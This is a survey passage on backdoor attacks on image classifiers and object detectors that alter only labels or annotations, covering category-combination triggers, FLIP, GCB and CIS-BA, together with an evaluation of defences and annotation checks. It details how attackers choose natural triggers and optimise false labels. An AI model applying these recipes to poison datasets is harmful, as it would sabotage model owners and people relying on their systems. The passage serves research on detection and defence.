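Chen and colleagues report an ASR of 98% in their abstract, but this is the highest value at any point in training. A victim would normally keep the version of the model with the best mAP on clean validation images, and those versions had ASRs of 85% to 96%. Stopping training early would not have prevented the attack, because in the run they examined, the ASR levelled off in the same epoch (a pass through the training data) as the model's ordinary performance.

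Clean models fail on 9% to 37% of the trigger images, perhaps because a traffic light in a crowded street is often small or half hidden. Chen and colleagues therefore calculate the ASR only on trigger images that the clean model gets right. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) point out more generally that attack success can't be compared between categories without knowing how often a clean model makes the same error.

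The precaution complicates comparisons between the two models. Chen and colleagues call ML-GCN the more vulnerable, and its ASR on COCO is higher, at 96% against 89%. But the attack spoils more images for ML-Decoder. Of 1,000 trigger images, the clean ML-GCN handles 634 correctly, and the attack spoils about 609 of those, while the clean ML-Decoder handles 904 correctly, and the attack spoils about 805. On VOC 2012, the two models have nearly the same ASR.

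A small drop in mAP can hide a large drop in one category. On VOC 2007, poisoning 5% of the images means deleting about 250 of the 713 "car" labels, or 35%. ML-Decoder's mAP fell by 1.5 percentage points, which is a total of 30 points of average precision across the 20 categories. If most of that loss fell on cars, an owner who checked each category separately would see it. Xu, Yang and colleagues repeated the attack in *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* and measured an average precision for the attacked category of only about 75% on VOC 2007 and 73% on VOC 2012.

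The evidence for the other two attack goals is weaker. Chen and colleagues poisoned about 1.4% of the images and trained ML-Decoder on COCO to report a nonexistent truck, and to report a truck in place of a traffic light. They present the results as training curves and call both the mean average precision (mAP) and the attack success rate (ASR) satisfactory.

They also tried the method on more than 800,000 Reuters news stories that editors had sorted into 103 topics. The trigger was the combination of three topic codes, M141, M14 and MCAT, and the attack deleted MCAT. The ASR was 91.6% at a poisoning rate of 5%. The three codes are nested. MCAT covers markets in general, M14 covers commodity markets, and M141 covers soft commodities such as coffee. Any story about soft commodities therefore has all three codes, so the trigger is effectively a single narrow topic. An owner could undo the attack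 with a rule that adds MCAT to every story coded M14.

### Seven defences, mostly designed for image triggers

Chen and colleagues tried or considered seven defences and concluded that their attack evades them. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that every defence must rely on an assumption about the trigger or the clean data, because otherwise a trigger can't be distinguished from any other feature. Results like Chen and colleagues' therefore call for caution, since a defence may fail because the attack is strong or only because the attack doesn't fit the defence's assumption.

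**Trigger reconstruction** methods search for a patch that would make a model misbehave. Chen and colleagues did not run any of them, arguing that their attack adds no patch to find. The argument is sound, but it doesn't measure how well the backdoor resists detection.

**STRIP** blends a suspicious image with clean ones and checks whether the prediction stays suspiciously constant. The researchers blended one trigger image with 50 clean images. The model still often predicted people and cars, so blending had not destroyed the trigger, and traffic lights showed no notable anomaly. This is very little evidence because they tested only one trigger image. STRIP also suits backdoors that force a particular output, since a constant wrong answer stands out. A backdoor that suppresses "traffic light" is harder to notice because most photographs contain no traffic light.

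**Saliency maps.** Grad-CAM highlights the parts of an image that raise a category's score. In the disappearance attack, it highlighted the traffic light but not the person or the car. The trigger in this attack lowers the score, so Grad-CAM would not display it, though Chen and colleagues count the result as a successful evasion. In the attack that produces a false truck, the map mainly highlighted the car, which is part of the trigger, but as they suggest, a defender might have taken this for an ordinary confusion between cars and trucks.

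**Activation clustering** is a defence that splits the training images sharing a label into two groups, according to the activity in the model's last hidden layer. A small, separate group suggests poisoning. Chen and colleagues applied it to images labelled "truck" and got groups of 56% and 44%, which gave no sign of a poisoned minority.

The test did not use the strongest version of this defence. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) explains that the algorithm always produces two groups, even when there is no poison, so the result depends on how the defender interprets them. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018), which introduced the defence, compared several ways of interpreting the groups and found that the best was to retrain the model without one group and see how the new model classifies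 it. Chen and colleagues instead compared group sizes and looked at plots of the groups. Images with many labels also differ in many ways, so a split between, say, motorways and city streets could hide a smaller difference caused by the poison.

A better reading of the groups might still have failed. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) tested activation clustering on backdoors that exist in models nobody has poisoned. It scored how clearly the two groups separate, but the scores for sets with and without backdoor images overlapped, and some entirely clean sets looked more suspicious than the sets with backdoor images. False labels also make detection harder because the defender examines a model that has already learned to fit them. On a single-label attack, Dey and Islam found that checking labels against similar images was barely better than chance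 with the poisoned model's features, but the same check worked well with features from a model that had never seen the labels.

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned part of the backdoored ML-Decoder on 5,000 correctly labelled COCO images for five epochs, and the ASR fell from about 89% to 65%. This test is the best evidence that the backdoor is hard to remove, and it does not depend on any assumption about patches. But the fine-tuning was mild. They froze the layers that extract image features, and at the training set's rate of 1.5%, only about 75 of the 5,000 images would contradict the backdoor. A defender who suspected the combination could collect many more such images.

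Pruning removes neurons that are inactive on clean images, on the assumption that the backdoor uses neurons with no other function. As Chen and colleagues removed more neurons, mAP fell and the ASR rose. They suggest that some of the removed neurons had been suppressing the backdoor. A simpler explanation is that a damaged model misses more traffic lights with or without a backdoor, and each miss counts as a successful attack. Pruning a clean model in the same way would have shown how much of the rise was due to the backdoor. The defence's assumption also does not fit this attack, because neurons that respond to people and cars are active on clean images too.

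DeepSweep is an input preprocessing defence that transforms images to make the trigger unrecognisable. Chen and colleagues first retrained the whole model on 10,000 transformed clean images so that it could cope with the changes. The ASR fell from 90% to 38%, but mAP also fell from 90% to 70%, a loss few owners would accept. A model this much worse would miss many traffic lights even without a backdoor, so some of the 38% probably came from ordinary errors rather than the attack.

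Methods that look for a foreign pattern in the images find none, because the attacker changed only the annotations. Brief retraining on a few thousand clean images weakens the backdoor without removing it. None of the seven methods checks the annotations against the images, so the results do not show that the attack evades defences in general. Within a year, *Defending against Clean-Image Backdoor Attack in Multi-Label Classification* (2024) proposed a defence specifically for this attack, based on a difference in how the model's weights converge during training.

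### A backdoor or a systematic error?

Tired annotators who skipped the traffic lights in crowded street scenes could produce exactly the same training data as an attacker, and the resulting model could be the same too. People would call it a backdoor if the labels came from an attacker and a systematic error if they came from tired annotators, but no one could tell which it was by inspecting the model.

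Khaddaj and colleagues argue more generally that, without further assumptions, the line between a trigger and a natural feature is largely artificial. They pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet without changing any labels, and the trained model became more likely to classify any picture with a hat as a cat. They then showed that an attacker doesn't need to alter the training data, because adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet model label it "tennis ball". Earlier researchers had found that antlers make a model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, more likely to label a picture "deer".

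They propose looking for the strongest feature in the training data. They define a feature's strength as how much the model's output on images with that feature changes when one more training image has it. A backdoor trigger should score highly, since a small number of poisoned images has to change the model's behaviour a great deal. If a natural feature scores even higher, an attacker could use it instead, so a defender has reason to worry about it too. It is unclear how the combination of a person, a car and a traffic light would rank, because it is common and the individual objects also appear in thousands of correctly labelled images.

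The attacker's purpose and degree of control still differ. A yellow square on a stop sign triggers a backdoor only when someone puts it there. People, cars and traffic lights often appear together at ordinary junctions, so a backdoor triggered by that combination would go off whether or not the attacker wanted it to. This suits an attacker who wants to make a competitor's product unreliable better than one who wants a failure at a particular place and time.

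An attacker could regain control by using a combination that rarely occurs. Chen and colleagues tested this by pasting television monitors into the top left corner of 231 car pictures from VOC 2012 and labelling them only "tvmonitor". At a poisoning rate of 4%, the model missed the car in 91.8% of test images made the same way. But the attacker now has to create and add images, which loses the method's main advantage. Because the monitor was always in the same corner and at the same relative size, the model may also have learned to respond to a pasted rectangle instead of to a car and a monitor together. That would make the trigger much like the image triggers of 2020 to 2022.

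As with the umbrella trigger of 2020, ordinary test images can set off the natural version. COCO's validation set of 40,504 images would include about 600 trigger images if they were as common there as in the training set. Failures on these images would hardly affect the model's mAP, but an owner who measured how often the model finds traffic lights in scenes with people and cars would notice them. The owner would have to think of checking that combination, out of 82,160 possible combinations of three categories. The validation labels must also be correct. If the same contractor had labelled those images by the same rule, the annotations would also omit the traffic lights, and the model's failures would count as correct answers.

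## 2023 to 2026: label-only attacks, their cost in accuracy, and checks on annotations

An attacker who can change only labels needs a trigger that already occurs in the training images. The owner's clean test images usually come from the same source, so some of them contain the trigger too, and the backdoored model mislabels those images.

Suppose 5% of the photographs in a training set show cloudy weather, and the attacker relabels all of these as "ship". About 500 of 10,000 test photographs will be cloudy as well. A model that has learned the backdoor calls most of them ships, so its clean accuracy drops although nobody has tampered with the test images. Leaving aside the cloudy photographs that really show ships,

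loss of clean accuracy ≈ p × s × a,

where p is the share of test images that contain the trigger, s is the ASR on those images, and a is a clean model's accuracy on them. With values of 5%, 90% and 94%, the loss is 4.2 percentage points. For a pasted yellow square, p is zero, because ordinary test images don't contain one.

The attacker therefore has to trade ASR against clean accuracy. More false labels make the backdoor easier to learn, but they require a more common trigger. In tests by Xu and colleagues on six image datasets, one earlier label-only attack needed a poisoning rate of 10% to reach an average ASR of 50.9%, and it lowered clean accuracy by 8.6 points.

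In the version published at the AI conference AAAI in 2026, they call the loss "directly proportional to the poison rate". In a later revision, they describe the relationship as an association seen in experiments and add that the loss need not equal the poisoning rate. The revised wording is more accurate because the model may learn the trigger imperfectly, which lowers s, or may learn a looser rule and also fail on images that merely resemble the trigger.

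On a multi-label model, the loss falls mainly on the category whose label the attacker changes, as with the deleted "car" labels of 2023.

### FLIP: labels that imitate a triggered image

*Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) presents FLIP, an attack that doesn't need a natural trigger. The attacker chooses a trigger that appears in none of the training images, such as a faint wave pattern over the whole image. The attacker then looks for false labels that make the unaltered images change the model's weights in the same way as triggered images would.

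The attacker first trains several models on a conventionally poisoned copy of the data and saves their weights along the way. From a saved set of weights θk, the attacker compares two training steps. One uses a batch that includes triggered images and leads to the weights θk+1. The other uses the same batch without the trigger and with adjustable labels, and leads to φk+1. The attacker adjusts the labels to minimise

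‖θk+1 − φk+1‖² / ‖θk+1 − θk‖².

A value of zero would mean the relabeled clean images moved the model exactly as the triggered images did. The denominator keeps large steps early in training from dominating.

At this stage a label can be a mixture, such as 40% truck and 60% deer, which a human annotator could not submit. The attacker therefore ranks the images by how much the share of the largest wrong class exceeds that of the correct class, and labels each of the highest-ranked images with its largest wrong class alone.

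Jha and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. They used the wave pattern as the trigger and tried to make the model misclassify trucks.

| Labels changed | Poisoning rate | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 92.4% | 0.1% |
| 150 | 0.3% | 92.3% | 12.4% |
| 300 | 0.6% | 92.1% | 54.9% |
| 500 | 1% | 91.7% | 87.2% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 90.7% | 99.4% |
| 1,500 | 3% | 89.9% | 99.8% |

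Clean accuracy falls here even though the test images contain no wave pattern, so natural triggers are not the only cause of the loss. False labels also mislead the model about the kind of image that carries them. Dey and Islam examined 1,500 labels changed by FLIP and found that 1,297 belonged to trucks, about a quarter of the trucks in the training set. Xu and colleagues measured the loss by class and found an average of 1.7%, but 13.3% in the class under attack.

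FLIP works better with some triggers than others. With a trigger that changed three pixels, 1,500 false labels produced an ASR of only 30%. The category-combination attack of 2023 needed about ten times as many false labels as FLIP in this single-label setting, where it amounts to relabelling random images of the source class.

The two groups disagree about how much the attacker must know about the victim's model. Jha and colleagues designed labels for ResNet-32 and got an ASR of 98% on the related ResNet-18. Xu and colleagues got 86% on a network similar to the attacker's but only 3% on a vision transformer. Their trigger had to work on images of every class, a harder task that may explain part of the gap.

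Labels can also come from a model instead of people. In knowledge distillation, a "student" model trains on the predictions of a "teacher" model. Jha and colleagues found that a conventionally backdoored teacher with an ASR of 99.9% produced a student with an ASR of only 0.2%, presumably because the student's training data didn't contain the trigger. A version of FLIP in which the teacher supplies mixed labels did pass the backdoor to the student.

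### Picking a natural feature by formula

*Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* also uses a natural trigger, but replaces cloudy weather with a feature the attacker can calculate. The attacker computes a weighted sum of the nine pixel values in the bottom right corner of each image, then relabels the 5% of training images with the highest sums as the target class. Because the attacker sets the cut-off, the feature is exactly as common as the poisoning rate requires, and every training image that has it is labeled as the target class.

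The attacker can then use a test image whose corner already scores highly, or slightly edit the corner of any other image. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-20 model, the attack succeeded on 90% of images that had the feature naturally and 48% of edited ones. With a small vision transformer, the figures were 63% and 39%.

The higher figure for natural images also measures the damage to clean accuracy. If 5% of test images have the feature and the model misclassifies 90% of them, about 4.5% of the images from other classes get the attacker's label without being edited. The paper still describes the drop in accuracy at higher poisoning rates as "quite slight". Lowering the rate to 2% would limit the damage, but at that rate most edited images failed to trigger the backdoor.

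The paper also argues that the 2023 attack is not a traditional backdoor, because the attacker must wait for photographs that already contain the right objects. Editing nine pixels removes the need to wait, but at these settings it worked less than half the time on CIFAR-10.

### Letting a network search for the trigger

Xu and colleagues search for a trigger feature that the model can learn from very few false labels. They set three requirements. The trigger must already exist in the training images, because the attacker cannot add it. Images with the trigger must be easy for a model to tell apart from images without it. The trigger must also be irrelevant to the classes. If it were "has wings", relabelling would make the model worse at recognising birds and aeroplanes.

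Their method, Generative Clean-Image Backdoors (GCB), trains three neural networks together. The generator G takes a real image x, its label y and a code c, which is 0 or 1, and returns an altered image x̂ = G(x, c, y). The discriminator D tries to tell altered images from real ones. The recogniser Q looks at an altered image and guesses whether c was 0 or 1. The revised paper writes the joint objective as

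min over G, Q; max over D:  E[log D(x, y)] + E[log(1 − D(x̂, y))] + λ·Linfo,

Linfo = −E[log Q(c | x̂, y)],

where E stands for an average over the training images and random codes, and λ sets the weight of the last term.

The first two terms form the adversarial loss, which serves the requirement of existence. The discriminator is trained to raise these terms and the generator is trained to lower them, which it can do only by producing images that pass for real ones.

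The last term, the information loss, encourages separability. The loss is 0.69 when the recogniser gives the true code a probability of 0.5, and 0.01 when that probability is 0.99. The generator can lower this loss only by making images with c = 1 look different from images with c = 0. Adding a bright purple square to one group would make the code easy to recognise, but the discriminator would detect it because real images have no such square. The generator therefore tends towards a difference that already exists among real images.

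Xu and colleagues try to make the trigger irrelevant to the classes by choosing c at random, independently of the label, and giving all three networks the label. This makes the generator less likely to turn every image with c = 1 into a cat, but, as the revision acknowledges, it does not guarantee that the trigger is irrelevant.

The networks mostly selected differences in colour, such as background colour for faces. For handwritten digits, they selected stroke thickness.

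When Xu and colleagues removed the discriminator, the ASR on CIFAR-10 fell from 100% to 9% at a poisoning rate of 1%. The generator had probably learned to fool the recogniser with patterns that had no effect on the victim's model. When they removed the information loss and relabelled the darkest 1% of images instead, the ASR was 43%. Removing the labels barely lowered the ASR, to 99%, but many altered images then collapsed towards a single pattern and lost their original content.

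#### From the search to the attack

Once training is complete, the attacker applies the recogniser to the real training images outside the target class and gives each one the score

s(x, y) = Q(c = 1 | x, y) − Q(c = 0 | x, y).

A high score means the image already shows the feature. The attacker relabels the highest-scoring images and leaves their pixels unchanged. On CIFAR-10, a rate of 0.5% means relabelling 225 of the 45,000 eligible images.

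At test time, the attacker runs an image through the generator with c = 1 and gives the result to the victim's model. The revised paper includes a simple guarantee:

ASR ≥ 1 − δ − ε.

Here δ is the share of naturally high-scoring images that the model fails to assign to the target class, and ε measures how much the generator's images differ, as a group, from those natural ones (the total variation distance). If δ is 5% and ε is 10%, the ASR is at least 85%. The result holds for any model, but Xu and colleagues do not calculate ε for real images. The bound also does not limit the loss of clean accuracy.

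The generator's images show the feature more strongly than the relabelled training images. This may partly explain how the attack avoids a large loss of accuracy, since only a small share of natural images have the feature and the attacker adds a strong version when needed.

But a GCB attacker needs access to the inputs, because every image has to pass through a neural network before it reaches the victim. Such access is plausible for pictures uploaded to a website, but much less so for the camera of a moving car. In the 2023 attack, any photograph of the right street scene could trigger the backdoor. The GCB attacker must also give the generator the image's correct label, and Xu and colleagues did not test what happens when the attacker has to estimate it.

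A new model trained on altered CIFAR-10 images with correct labels reached 91.2% accuracy on altered test images, compared with 93.9% for ordinary images. This suggests that the altered images still show the original objects. However, the test is not conclusive, because the generator received the correct label for each image and could have left traces of that label in the picture.

#### Over 90% on single labels, about 70% on several

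The main result from Xu and colleagues, on six single-label datasets, is an ASR above 90% at a poisoning rate of 0.5% or less, with clean accuracy falling by at most one percentage point. On average, at a rate of 0.5%, the ASR was 92.1% and clean accuracy fell by 0.6 points. With 0.1% of labels changed, the ASR was 98.5% on CIFAR-10 but 45.9% on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes. An attacker who could see only a tenth of the training set achieved an ASR of 90.3% on CIFAR-10 and 68.2% on CIFAR-100.

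They also compared GCB with the category-combination attack of Chen and colleagues on two multi-label datasets at a 5% poisoning rate. The source class is the category under attack.

| Dataset and attack | ASR | mAP, all categories | Average precision, source class |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC 2007, Chen and colleagues | 87.5% | 91.8% | 74.8% |
| VOC 2007, GCB | 67.5% | 93.9% | 93.5% |
| VOC 2012, Chen and colleagues | 85.2% | 91.3% | 72.6% |
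| VOC 2012, GCB | 70.1% | 93.7% | 93.4% |

GCB is much harder to notice from performance on clean images, because the source class still scores close to the overall average. But it fails on about three in ten triggered images, at ten times the poisoning rate of the headline single-label result. The small VOC datasets may be one reason, since about 5,000 varied photographs give a generator little to learn from.

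The ASRs in the table also measure different things. For the older attack, the ASR is the share of naturally occurring combinations on which the model fails, while for GCB it is the share of attacker-edited images on which it fails. The older attack's results also vary more with the choice of category, with a standard deviation of 14 points on VOC 2007, compared with 7 for GCB.

#### Defences that work against it

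Xu and colleagues tried nine defences against the single-label version of GCB on CIFAR-10. Six left the ASR at 100%, and the most effective, MSPC, reduced it to 24%. Five training methods designed to tolerate random label errors also left the ASR at 100%, probably because GCB's false labels follow a consistent pattern.

The revised paper reports more successful defences. Fine-tuning with FT-SAM on 2,500 clean images reduced the ASR to 1.8% without lowering clean accuracy, and another method, SAU, reduced it to 5.4%. On CIFAR-100, a defence that first trains the model without labels reduced the ASR to 1.3% but lowered clean accuracy by eight points. Another defence uses CLIP, a model already trained on images and captions, to separate suspicious examples from the rest. It reduced the ASR to zero and lowered clean accuracy by less than two points.

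The last two defences get some of their information from a source that the false labels have not influenced. This approach also matters for the automatic annotation checks discussed below.

### CIS-BA: the position of two objects as the trigger

In object detection, each bounding box records an object's position as well as its category, so an annotator can build a trigger from the relation between two objects. *CIS-BA* (Zhao, Lang and colleagues, 2025) uses a person holding an umbrella overhead. The attacker can change only the annotations, not the images or the training.

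This trigger resembles the umbrella trigger of 2020, but that attack required artificial training images and control over training. This trigger is also narrower than a combination of categories, since a closed umbrella at someone's side should not activate the backdoor even though the image contains a person and an umbrella.

The attacker first chooses a category to pair with the one under attack. Zhao and colleagues score each candidate by adding the share of cases in which the two objects' boxes overlap to the boxes' average intersection over union. A high score suggests that the objects regularly interact rather than just appear in the same photograph.

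The attacker then describes the chosen interaction with inequalities. Image coordinates start at the top left, so smaller y values are higher up. With p for the person's box and u for the umbrella's, the conditions are

yu,min < yp,min < yu,max,

xu,min < xp,min < xu,max,

xu,min < xp,max < xu,max.

The top of the person box must lie between the top and bottom of the umbrella box, and both sides of the person box must lie within the umbrella box's width. An umbrella box from (100, 50) to (300, 150) and a person box from (150, 120) to (250, 400) meet these conditions. If the person moves 60 pixels to the right, the right edge of the person box moves to 310, which is outside the umbrella box's width.

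COCO's annotations already contain the boxes, so the attacker can find every matching pair without looking at the images. Zhao and colleagues found 3,645 pairs in 1,779 of the 118,287 training images, a poisoning rate of 1.5%. They changed "person" to "stop sign" in each pair, or deleted the person's box. They then fine-tuned the one-stage detectors YOLOv3 and YOLOv8 on the altered annotations.

#### Tests on video

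To test the detectors outside COCO, the researchers filmed nine videos with a phone, about 17,000 frames. Six videos varied the light, the viewing angle and the distance, up to 17 metres, while the person kept the umbrella overhead. In the other three, the umbrella moved in and out of the trigger position, and they swapped in a different person or umbrella.

| Frames | Attacker's goal | YOLOv3 | YOLOv8 |
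|---|---|---|---|
| Varied light, angle and distance | Person becomes a stop sign | 99.7% | 99.2% |
| Varied light, angle and distance | Person vanishes | 99.7% | 98.8% |
| Moving umbrella, trigger present | Person becomes a stop sign | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| Moving umbrella, trigger present | Person vanishes | 95.4% | 95.9% |
| Moving umbrella, trigger absent | Person becomes a stop sign | 1.1% | 3.9% |
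| Moving umbrella, trigger absent | Person vanishes | 0.5% | 1.6% |

The last two rows show how often the attack activated when it should not have, so lower values are better for the attacker. In one video, YOLOv8 misclassified the person as a stop sign in 11% of the frames without the trigger. Most mistakes occurred when the umbrella was near the edge of the permitted area, where a shift of a few pixels determines whether it counts as a trigger.

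The low rates suggest that the detectors learned the relation and not just the presence of an umbrella. YOLOv3's internal outputs are consistent with this, since the part of the network that processes areas large enough to include both objects responded to the trigger and the part that processes smaller areas did not.

Attacks on both objects also worked. When Zhao and colleagues relabelled the person as a stop sign and the umbrella as a boat, YOLOv3 made both mistakes in nearly every triggered frame. Deleting both boxes made it miss both objects in 95% of frames.

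These are strong results for an attack that changes no training images, especially compared with the 2022 T-shirt trigger, which needed extra photographs for poor light and long distances. But the evidence is narrower than the number of frames suggests. At 60 frames per second, the nine videos last less than five minutes in total, neighbouring frames are nearly identical, and all the videos use the same interaction. The researchers also do not report how often a clean detector misses a person under an umbrella, though this would probably be rare in most of these scenes.

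#### What the owner might notice

On clean COCO validation images, YOLOv3's mAP at a 50% overlap threshold fell from 68.9% to 68.0% when the attack trained it to mistake people for stop signs, and to 68.6% when the attack trained it to miss people. YOLOv8's mAP changed by less than 0.2 points either way. Zhao and colleagues conclude that performance alone would hardly reveal the attack.

But the trigger is natural, so the validation images should contain it too. If it is as common there as in the training set, about 75 of the 5,000 images show it, with roughly 150 people under umbrellas. Mislabeling them all as stop signs would hardly change the score for "person", because COCO contains so many other people. Stop signs are much rarer, so 150 false ones could ruin that category's score. YOLOv3's loss of 0.9 points over 80 categories totals 72 points of average precision, enough for one category's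 score to have fallen nearly to zero. Zhao and colleagues do not report scores by category, so this is a guess.

The attacker also depends on what the dataset contains. In tests with fewer altered images, the ASR levelled off once the poisoning rate passed 0.9%, or about 1,060 COCO images. If an interaction appears in fewer images than that, the attacker has to choose another.

The researchers also tested the attack against existing defences. Detector Cleanse, the blending test from BadDet, flagged 17% of 30 triggered images when the attack made the detector label people as stop signs, and 3% when it made the detector miss them. Blending in another object probably disrupts the relation between person and umbrella. Maps of influential image regions showed no suspicious spot. The researchers report no measurements for a third defence, DJANGO, which searches for a small trigger pattern, but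 argue that no such pattern exists.

None of these defences checks the annotations, which are the only thing the attacker changed. A box around a person with the label "stop sign" is an obvious error, and several such labels on people under umbrellas would be hard to explain as honest mistakes. If 1.5% of the training images are poisoned, a reviewer who checks 200 at random has a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The chance falls to 63% at GCB's rate of 0.5%, and to 18% at 0.1%.

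### Checking labels with a model that never saw them

Automatic checks can cover every label, but they often rely on a model trained on the same labels. Xu and colleagues tried CleanLab, a tool that flags labels to which the model assigns a low probability. It did not isolate GCB's false labels, because the model assigned them probabilities as high as those of correct labels.

Dey and Islam measured how much of this problem comes from the check and how much from the features it uses. They attacked CIFAR-10 with FLIP at a poisoning rate of 3% and assumed the defender had no trusted labels and did not know the trigger. They ran the same checks on features from different models.

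One check finds the 20 training images most similar to a given image and calculates the share with a different label:

d(i) = (number of the 20 neighbours whose label differs from that of image i) / 20.

If 18 of the 20 images most similar to an image labelled "cat" are labelled "dog", the score is 0.9 and the "cat" label is suspicious. Dey and Islam rate each check by the probability that a random false label scores higher than a random correct one, so guessing gives 0.5.

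For dogs relabelled mostly as cats, the check scored 0.546 with features from the poisoned model and 0.967 with features from DINOv2, a public image model trained without labels. It scored 0.995 with features from a third model, which had the same design as the poisoned one but was trained on the correct labels. A defender could not build this third model without already having the correct labels. Its purpose was to show that ordinary supervised training produces suitable features and that fitting the false labels spoils them.

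The advantage applies only to checks that compare an image with its label. Activation clustering does not, and its score on the same attack fell from 0.903 with the poisoned model's features to 0.122 with DINOv2's. The poisoned model separates the relabelled images because it was trained on their altered labels, and DINOv2 was not trained on those labels.

#### Retraining after the check

Dey and Islam also deleted the suspicious images and retrained the model. Their best check compares each image with the average features of every class and flags it if another class fits better than the labeled one. They compared this check with SPECTRE, a defense that Jha and colleagues recommend against FLIP. SPECTRE searches the poisoned model's features for unusual images.

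| Attack | Check | Images deleted | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer | None | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Truck to deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Truck to deer | Class averages, DINOv2 | 2,981 | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dog to cat | None | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dog to cat | SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dog to cat | Class averages, DINOv2 | 2,728 | 91.9% | 24.3% |

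The new check removed the truck attack and recovered most of the lost accuracy, but it only weakened the dog attack. Part of the remaining 24.3% is ordinary misclassification, since a model trained on correct labels also classifies 6.1% of the triggered dogs as cats.

The difference between the attacks reflects how similar the classes are. Before running the attacks, Dey and Islam counted the images that would still match most of their neighbours if given the target label. They found none for trucks labelled as deer and 265 for dogs labelled as cats. Two other pairs, with counts of 72 and 82, also kept an ASR of about 24% after the check. The count therefore separated the only easy pair tested from the hard pairs, but it did not rank the hard pairs.

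A good detection score did not always lead to a safe model. Confident Learning, the method behind CleanLab, scored 0.959 on the dog attack with DINOv2 features, slightly above the class-average check's 0.951. But after equal numbers of deletions, the retrained model had an ASR of 67% with Confident Learning and 26% with the class-average check. The score covers the whole ranking, while a defender deletes only the top-ranked images, and Confident Learning found far fewer of the false labels there. Dey and Islam therefore recommend judging a check by the retrained model. An attacker who knows which check the owner will use can also evade much of that check.

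The check runs DINOv2 once over the training set, which took 8% of the time needed to train the victim's model, whereas SPECTRE requires a full training run before it can begin. DINOv2 already handles images like those in CIFAR-10 very well, but its features may not group similar objects as neatly in medical scans or satellite images, which Dey and Islam did not test.

#### Would this work on multi-label annotations?

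Dey and Islam tested their neighbour check only on images with one label each, and it would probably struggle with the category-combination attack. FLIP changed the labels of about a quarter of the trucks, so most of a relabelled truck's neighbours were still labelled "truck". Chen and colleagues, by contrast, changed the labels of every image that contained the trigger.

In the earlier example, 600 images showed a person and a car, and 150 of these also showed a traffic light. Suppose each image's neighbours are other street scenes from this group. Before the attack, only a quarter of them have the label "traffic light", so even a correct "traffic light" label differs from the annotations of most neighbours. After the attack, none of the 600 has the label, so each false annotation matches those of all its neighbours and the check would find nothing wrong. The check could be more effective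 if the image model separated junctions with traffic lights from those without, and if enough of the similar junctions lacked a person or a car and so kept their labels.

The broader idea of checking labels against a model that never saw them is more promising. An owner could run an independently trained detector over the images and list every traffic light it finds that the annotations omit. The list would be long, because honest annotators also overlook small objects. The owner could then check whether the omissions cluster in images that also contain particular other categories.

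Counting how often labels occur together might also help detect the attack. After the attack in the example, 4% of all images have the label "traffic light". If traffic lights were unrelated to people and cars, about 24 of the 600 images should have it, and the chance of finding none would be far below one in a billion. Some combinations are absent for good reason, such as aeroplanes in kitchens, so someone would have to look at the relevant images whenever a combination is suspiciously absent.

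The owner of an object detection dataset could run the neighbour check on individual boxes. If a cropped picture of a person had the label "stop sign", nearly all its neighbours would be labelled "person". If the attacker deleted the box, there would be nothing to crop, and the owner would again need an independent detector to find the missing person.

Deleting the suspicious images, as Dey and Islam did, is also a poor remedy for missing labels. If the owner removed the 150 images with unlabeled traffic lights, the model would no longer be trained on traffic lights marked as absent. But none of the remaining 450 images with a person and a car would contain a traffic light, so the data would still associate that combination with the absence of traffic lights. Restoring the 150 labels would remove the false association and keep the images.

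## 2021: poisoned source data misdirects unsupervised domain adaptation

Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2021) described an early attack on domain adaptation that used no trigger in *Understanding the Limits of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Data Poisoning*. They added poisoned examples to the labelled source data of several unsupervised domain adaptation (UDA) methods, exploiting the way these methods match the source and target domains. In some tests, the adapted models then misclassified more than 99% of the target images, although the attacker had not altered the target data or the training procedure.

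### How alignment methods work

Alignment methods train a network to give source images (such as photographs) and target images (such as drawings) similar features, the numbers that represent an image inside the network.

Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, did this with a network called DANN, which has three parts. A feature extractor produces the features, a label predictor guesses the class, and a domain classifier guesses whether the image is a photograph or a drawing. The feature extractor and the label predictor together minimise

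(label error on source images) − λ × (domain classifier's error on all images),

where λ sets the balance between the terms. The domain classifier minimises its own error. Because of the minus sign, training favours features from which the domain classifier cannot tell the domains apart.

However, similar features do not guarantee matching classes. Drawings of kettles could end up with the features of photographed teapots, and the domain classifier would still fail to tell drawings from photographs. Long, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Conditional Adversarial Domain Adaptation*, warned that two distributions may still differ even when the domain classifier cannot tell them apart. Their method, CDAN, multiplies the features by the model's predicted class probabilities before passing them to the domain classifier. The domain classifier can then compare photographs classified as kettles with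 drawings classified as kettles. For the drawings, these predictions are pseudo-labels, so CDAN depends on most of them being right.

Saito, Watanabe and colleagues (2017), in *Maximum Classifier Discrepancy for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, used two label predictors instead of a domain classifier. Their method, MCD, repeats three steps:

1. Train the feature extractor and both predictors on the labelled source images.
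2. Hold the features fixed and train the predictors to disagree on target images while staying accurate on source images.
3. Hold the predictors fixed and change the features to reduce the disagreement.

The disagreement on one image is the average difference between the two sets of K class probabilities,

d = (1/K) Σ |p1k − p2k|.

If one predictor gives "kettle" 0.9 and "teapot" 0.1, and the other gives 0.4 and 0.6, d is 0.5. Predictors that agree on the source images tend to disagree on images unlike any in the source, so reducing d moves the target features towards the source features.

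### Two bounds on the target error

Mehra and colleagues analyse classification with two classes. Let h be the classifier applied to the features, and let eS(h) and eT(h) be its errors on the source and target domains. D1 measures how much the distributions of source and target features differ, from 0 if they are identical to 2 if they do not overlap.

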